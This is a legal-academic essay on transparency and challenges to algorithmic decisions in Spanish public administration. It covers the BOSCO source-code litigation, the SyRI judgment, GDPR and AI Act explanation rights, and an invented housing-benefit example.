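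Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions, reported that BOSCO was refusing the discount to widows who were entitled to it. The program also required a form of consent from large families that the rules didn't mention. On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the responsible ministry for the technical specification, the test results, the source code and any other documents explaining the program. The ministry didn't reply, which counted as a refusal.

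Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the national body that reviews such refusals. The ministry now argued that disclosure would endanger security, personal data and the state's intellectual property. It also argued that source code was not public information. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. It found the security argument unsupported but accepted the intellectual property argument.

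The ministry handed over a functional description and a set of test cases. In December 2021 a central administrative court held that these were enough to show how BOSCO worked. The court considered that an administrative body made the decision and that anyone who disagreed could appeal. It also accepted official warnings that attackers could search the code for unknown flaws and reach databases with information on disability or gender violence. The Audiencia Nacional, a higher court, upheld the ruling in April 2024.

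While that appeal was pending, Cotino Hueso wrote that BOSCO was clearly malfunctioning and pointed out that transparency bodies had decided other cases in favour of access, including a 2017 Catalan decision on an algorithm for education staff and a 2021 decision on the calculation of pensions. In August 2023, the Transparency Council had told the Interior Ministry to release the technical specification of VioGén, which assesses the risk of gender violence.

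Spain's Supreme Court overturned the earlier rulings on 11 September 2025 and ordered the state to give Civio the source code (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). It relied on Article 14 of Law 19/2013, which allows authorities to limit access in order to protect other interests, but only proportionately and after considering any greater interest in disclosure.

The Court accepted that the state owned the copyright. But copyright mainly exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the state had written BOSCO for a public purpose, outside the market. The risk of someone exploiting the code without permission did not justify keeping it secret. The state could reduce that risk by forbidding Civio to circulate the code or by imposing confidentiality, conditions much like those in Cotino's restricted layers.

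The Court noted that disclosing any program's code makes its vulnerabilities more serious, but if that were enough to refuse access, nobody could ever obtain source code. The lower court had not weighed the risk against the public interest, and outside scrutiny can also expose flaws early enough to fix them. The code contained no applicants' data. The Court weighed these risks against the discount's importance to poor households and the fact that an automated error can be repeated across many cases. It held that a functional description couldn't show exactly whether the program followed the law.

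### Did the Court take a side?

The classification mattered for BOSCO because Spanish copyright law doesn't protect regulations or official acts. Civio had argued that the program was the real rule applied to each applicant and so fell outside copyright. The Tribunal Supremo agreed with the state's lawyers that BOSCO is a tool for checking conditions that the law sets elsewhere, not a regulation or an administrative act. This rules out both the Italian label and Boix's, at least for this program.

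Boix Palop calls the judgment a turning point but regrets that the Court did not equate the algorithm with a regulation. He suspects that it avoided the issue because it could reach the same result by weighing interests. That reading is generous, because the Court expressly denied that BOSCO was a regulation. He has better support in another passage, where the Court said that the reasoning behind each automated decision lies in the code's parameters. The Court also described the code as an attempt to translate the legal rules into computer language. Copyright law also excludes official translations of regulations from protection, so a future claimant could try to rely on that description.

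Some opinion may be moving towards Boix's view. In 2021, De la Sierra counted the administrative lawyer Juli Ponce among the critics of Boix's thesis. By 2025, according to Boix, Ponce was criticising the Court for not treating BOSCO as a general rule.

The BOSCO case weakens Cotino's claim that the label has little practical effect, because classifying the algorithm as a regulation would have removed the copyright objection at the start. Civio still won without that label, but it took seven years. It won through a new reading of a 2013 statute, and updated interpretation was one of the two routes Cotino had proposed. Boix reports that BOSCO was still refusing eligible people long after Civio had found the errors.

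Huergo thinks the judgment matters much less than its admirers claim. As Boix reports his view, the result depended on Civio's reputation and on the state's ownership of the software, so it doesn't give everyone access to complex algorithms that private companies supply. The point about Civio is weak, because Law 19/2013 gives everyone a right of access and doesn't require applicants to explain their interest. The point about ownership is stronger, because much of the Court's reasoning on copyright would not apply to a contractor that sells its program to several governments. In its general ruling, the Court says only that transparency may "on occasions" require source code. Its reasoning on security should apply more widely, since any authority can claim that disclosure helps hackers.

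The Court also mentioned an AEPD decision of 6 November 2024, which classified BOSCO as making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The agency adopted the decision before Cotino became its president, so it does not indicate his view of the case.

### What the judgment doesn't require

Civio obtained the code of one program by asking for it. The judgment doesn't oblige authorities to publish their code for everyone, as they would have to if programs were regulations, or to consult the public before using one. In his 2026 article, Boix still describes the national rules on automated action as a bare minimum and hopes that parliament will soon declare algorithms to be rules in substance. The change he wants now depends on legislation as much as the change Cotino wants.

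The AI Act fills part of the gap with a public EU database of high-risk systems. Most of the documentation the Act requires is for operators and supervisors, although Cotino Hueso hopes that people will be able to get some of it through public information requests. Boix, relying on a study led by the criminal lawyer Lucía Martínez Garay, adds that the Act wouldn't cover the current versions of VioGén or of RisCanvi, which assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. To get information about those systems, an outsider still has to make a request like the one Civio made in 2018.

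## Giving reasons and challenging a decision

A register or a copy of the source code helps people who investigate a system, but someone who gets an unfavorable decision from the housing office needs to know why the office decided against her and how she can get the decision changed. Cotino treats this as a question of due process, meaning a fair chance to learn the case against you and answer it. He relies on the Spanish Constitution's ban on arbitrary public action (Article 9.3) and its guarantee of effective judicial protection (Article 24).

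### What authorities should tell people

Section XVIII of the non-binding Charter of Digital Rights, which the Spanish government adopted in 2021, comes closest to listing his demands. Under that section, the authority should provide general information about the system and an understandable statement of reasons in natural language rather than code or formulas. It should set out the relevant legal rules, the technology it used and the criteria by which it applied the rules to the case. If an official departs from the system's proposal, the authority should explain that too.

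Cotino Hueso recounts in *La Carta de Derechos Digitales* that the last duty was his own idea. He regards AI as a general advance for public administration, so he thinks citizens deserve to know why a human rejected its proposal. He also suggested requiring the authority to make sure the person knew when a decision essentially reproduced the system's proposal, but the Charter left this out. This second duty is the more useful of the two, because the first never applies to an official who signs whatever the system proposes.

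Cotino also reports a proposal by María Estrella Gutiérrez David, who studies algorithmic transparency. She wants authorities to state at the start whether they will automate all or part of a procedure, and at which stages, so that people can trace a mistake to a particular step. Spanish law makes this difficult because, although people can see the file on their case, Article 70.4 of Law 39/2015 excludes from it information held in applications, databases and internal reports. A risk score could easily fall under that exclusion.

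Cotino follows the administrative lawyer Eduardo Gamero Casado, who argues that an authority must state good reasons in the decision, not merely have them. Gamero concludes that an authority can't use a learning system if nobody can turn its output into comprehensible reasons. He also thinks the authority should have to show that the system recently passed an audit. He bases this on a 2001 ruling about speeding fines, in which the High Court of Castile and León held that a fine needs proof that the speed camera was working properly.

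### What the law requires now

Article 35 of Law 39/2015 requires a brief statement of the facts and legal grounds for most decisions that matter to people, including any that limit their rights or interests. Cotino is right that this applies whether or not the authority used an algorithm. But Article 35 doesn't mention software, so an office that reclaims a benefit can comply by stating what the claimant received, what she was entitled to and which rule applies, without disclosing that it picked her case because of a risk score.

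The GDPR goes further for solely automated decisions, letting the person obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. In 2020 the AEPD suggested that this should include the data used, the weight of each item, the error rates, any qualified human supervision and the audits. Cotino Hueso wanted the same detail for influential public systems that only advise, but he conceded that Spanish law did not clearly require it even for public decisions made without human involvement.

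The EU Court of Justice has since strengthened the duty. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

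The administrative lawyer Juli Ponce had proposed something very similar for the Charter, that the reasons should include how the variables would have had to change for the person to get a different result. The Charter left this out, so on this point binding EU law now gives people more than the Charter, which is not binding. But the right is firmly established only for decisions within Article 22.

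Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that a human takes. It applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the authority to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 26(11) adds a duty to notify people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, which is close to the notice Cotino wants. This duty has been postponed to December 2027, and an authority could argue that the right to an explanation is also delayed, since it depends on the high-risk classification.

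Neither right requires the authority to hand over source code, but most claimants lose little by this. As the BOSCO litigation showed, code can reveal that a program misapplies the law to everyone. It is much less useful for explaining a single refusal. With a learned model, the code may show how engineers trained it without showing why a particular claimant scored 83. Even with a simple program, the claimant also needs the data that the office entered about her. If the housing office told a family that it had compared an income of €24,000 with a limit of €22,000, they could see without reading any code that it had used their gross income.

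### Does choosing whom to inspect count?

All these rights are easiest to use against a decision. Many fraud tools only select files for an inspector to open, so they produce no decision to challenge. Huergo sees "almost total legal irrelevance" in such tools. As Cotino Hueso reports his argument, authorities usually needn't give reasons for preparatory acts, people usually can't appeal against them, and officials often already choose which files to open on subjective grounds. Huergo therefore considers it less sensitive to replace an inspector's hunch with an algorithm than to let an algorithm make the decision.

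Cotino admits that current Spanish rules and case law seem to favour Huergo. Tax law is the clearest example. In his chapter for *Repensando la Administración pública* (2021), by Ramió, Criado and colleagues, Cotino cites a 2007 decree that makes the tax authority's selection software confidential and rules out any appeal against the choice of whom to inspect. Spain's Supreme Court held in February 2020 that taxpayers have no right to escape investigation merely because the official inspection plan doesn't cover them.

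He objects that the selection shapes everything that follows. The software provides the starting point of the case and probably the pattern of wrongdoing that the inspector looks for. Someone who is fined would not have been fined without the flag, and someone the tool misses may escape a penalty they deserve. He sees a flight from the law in token human review, and thinks it happens particularly at the selection stage.

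Cotino reports a practical argument for secrecy from Adrián Todolí, a labour lawyer, who thinks companies could game a tool if they knew its code or the weight of each variable. Todolí would disclose only the types of data used and add audits, preferably independent ones. He also points out that inspections don't usually have a very high success rate, so better targeting would spare law-abiding businesses a good deal of trouble. That is a reason to use such tools, but people can rely on it only if somebody measures whether the targeting is better.

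### The SyRI judgment

Cotino relies mainly on a Dutch case about SyRI, a system for finding people likely to be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Public bodies agreed on a project and sent their data to an information bureau, which replaced names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. The bureau restored the names only of people who matched a risk profile and passed these cases to the ministry for a second analysis. The ministry then issued risk reports, which other authorities could use to open investigations. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education and health insurance.

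On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that this legislation was incompatible with Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which limits interference with private life. Lazcoz Moratinos and Castillo Parrilla (2020), in *Valoración algorítmica ante los derechos humanos*, stress that the court did not object to fraud detection itself. It accepted that the government had a pressing need to fight fraud and left standing a separate provision that let authorities share data for that purpose. The SyRI rules failed because their safeguards did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting people's privacy.

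The court gave most weight to transparency. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, even to the judges, because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour. The court therefore couldn't check whether the model worked or whether it needed so much data. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, or even that it had produced a risk report about them. According to Cotino's chapter in Ramió and colleagues, the judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against such a report.

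The court treated a risk report as having a significant effect on private life even before any investigation followed, which goes against Huergo's argument on that point. It left open whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied. A Spanish judge doesn't have to follow a Dutch court of first instance, but Spain is also bound by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The SyRI judgment supports Cotino Hueso's due-process reading less directly than he suggests. In his 2023 article on transparency, he wrote that the court had found breaches of rights such as equality and due process because SyRI was not transparent enough. But the breach the court declared was of the right to private life. It considered discrimination and people's ability to defend themselves as part of its reasoning on proportionality. As Lazcoz Moratinos and Castillo Parrilla explain, the authorities had used SyRI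 only in "problem" neighbourhoods. The court did not consider that disproportionate in itself, but it saw a risk of bias against poor people and migrants that nobody could check.

The claimants had also challenged the legislation as a whole. The case doesn't show that an individual can appeal against a single flag, and Huergo's argument is strongest on that point.

A French decision from a few weeks earlier suggests what a lawful scheme might need. In December 2019, the Constitutional Council upheld a three-year experiment in which tax and customs officials collected public posts from online platforms. Officials had to assess each person's situation before opening a case, could not rely on the software alone, and had to delete clearly irrelevant data within five days. Cotino draws on both rulings for a list of minimum safeguards and regards the Dutch court as the more demanding.

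### Routes of challenge

People can begin a challenge to a system by contesting whatever authorised it. A regulation that conflicts with a statute is void, and Cotino Hueso notes that people can sometimes challenge it directly or through an appeal against a decision based on it. In central government and Catalonia, people may also be able to challenge the resolution authorising automated administrative action, but most scoring tools won't have one because an official takes part. If technicians build a system that departs from the rules governing it, Cotino Hueso relies on Article 37 of Law 39/2015, which forbids authorities to depart from a general rule in an individual case. The housing office did this when it used gross income.

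More often people will attack the decision itself. Article 47 makes an act void for the gravest defects, such as violating the core of a fundamental right. Article 48 makes it voidable for other breaches of the law. The authority can review a void act at any time, but someone who misses the deadline for appealing against a voidable one has usually lost. Cotino thinks some errors and biases may make a decision only voidable. He says courts rarely hold an act void even for breaching Article 18 of the Constitution, which protects privacy and personal data.

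Under Article 49, later steps remain valid if they are independent of the defective one. Independent parts of a decision also remain valid, unless the authority would not have issued the decision without the defective part. The authority can also review void acts or revoke unfavourable ones on its own initiative. This is the most useful power when one bug has affected thousands of people, most of whom never appealed.

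Anyone who alleges a breach of a fundamental right can use a special, faster court procedure, though they have only ten days to start it. This procedure appeals to Cotino because fundamental rights bind public authorities directly, so a judge would find it harder to confine protection to formal administrative acts. The equality statute, Law 15/2022, is wider still. It expressly covers AI, and discrimination can consist of a practice, a criterion or a failure to act, so an authority that never tested its system for bias could be liable for the omission. But the statute protects only against discrimination on the grounds it lists, so it does not help the victim of a random error.

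Cotino considers data protection the default legal regime for public AI, because almost any system that produces a result about a person processes personal data. People can complain to the AEPD, which can order a public authority to correct or stop the processing but can't fine it or cancel the decision.

People can claim compensation for harm caused by the normal or abnormal working of a public service, so they needn't first identify a formal act to annul. They must prove a real loss that can be valued in money, although Law 15/2022 presumes moral harm once they have proved discrimination. In 2023 Cotino also placed hope in a proposed EU directive on AI liability, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

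### Looking past the formal act

These routes share a weakness because administrative law mostly refers to "acts" and "resolutions". A judge who reads those words narrowly could conclude that a score is neither, and that the person must wait for a decision that may never come. Cotino Hueso asks judges to "lift the veil" by examining how much the system really influenced the outcome in that setting and tracing any illegality back to its source, even if that is a preparatory act.

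Existing law partly supports Cotino's position. Under Article 112.1 of Law 39/2015, people can appeal against a preparatory act if it directly or indirectly decides the merits, leaves them unable to defend themselves or causes irreparable harm. A score that officials follow almost automatically could meet the first condition, but one that only gives a file priority probably couldn't. In the latter case, Cotino is asking judges to go beyond settled practice.

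### An invented example

Suppose a regional government pays a housing benefit to 20,000 people. A tool scores them all and flags 400. Officials ask these 400 for bank statements and find that the office has overpaid 100 of them. An official signs each of the 100 recovery orders and closes the other 300 cases.

The tool wrongly flagged 1.5% of all recipients, but 75% of its flags were wrong. The region could publish either figure as its error rate. A useful explanation would include both, along with how many overpayments officials find when they pick files at random.

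Under current law, the 300 have little they can appeal. The office took no final decision against them, and a request for bank statements is unlikely to count as irreparable harm. Their best option is the GDPR. Each can ask for a copy of their data, which should include the score if the office kept it. They can also have errors corrected, object to the processing or complain to the AEPD. They can demand an explanation of the logic if the flag counts as a solely automated decision with a significant effect. No official chose the 400, so the dispute would be about whether the effect was significant. The SyRI judgment helps them on that point, and their case would be stronger if the office had frozen their payments during the check.

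Equality law could support a group claim. If immigrants were 20% of recipients but 60% of the 300, that would be strong enough evidence to make the region justify its tool. But someone who sees only their own letter can't detect that pattern, so somebody would have to obtain the overall figures. Compensation would be realistic for a lost day's wages or an adviser's fee, but much less so for a few weeks of anxiety.

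On Cotino's reading, the office should tell the 300 that software selected them and explain the main factors, and a court should be able to examine the selection itself. In 2020 he also asked the Valencian government whether it would inform people whom its early-warning system had analysed but nobody had investigated. Ramió and colleagues include his criticism of the government's vague reply. In this example, his concern about informing people extends to the other 19,600 recipients.

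Suppose one of the 100 is a woman whom the office orders to repay €1,800. Because she has received a decision, she has far more rights. The office must hear her before it decides, state the facts and the rule, and tell her how to appeal. She can argue that she was entitled to the money or that the sum is wrong. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order, so she should also ask for a suspension. She can't count on learning about the tool, because the office can justify the debt from her bank statements alone. If the tool calculated the €1,800 and the official merely signed, she can argue that the decision was solely automated and demand the explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

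Cotino would require the office to tell her that the tool selected her, what it contributed and whether the official simply adopted its result. He would also let her challenge the order because of a defect in the selection. His approach needs a limit here, because none of the 100 orders would exist without the flags. If that were enough to annul them, people would keep money they had no right to, and the 300 would gain nothing. Huergo's position makes more sense for a debt that an official has proved independently. A court could annul an order when the tool supplied a fact or a sum that nobody checked. It could leave an unlawful selection to equality law, data protection law and compensation claims, which the 300 can also use.
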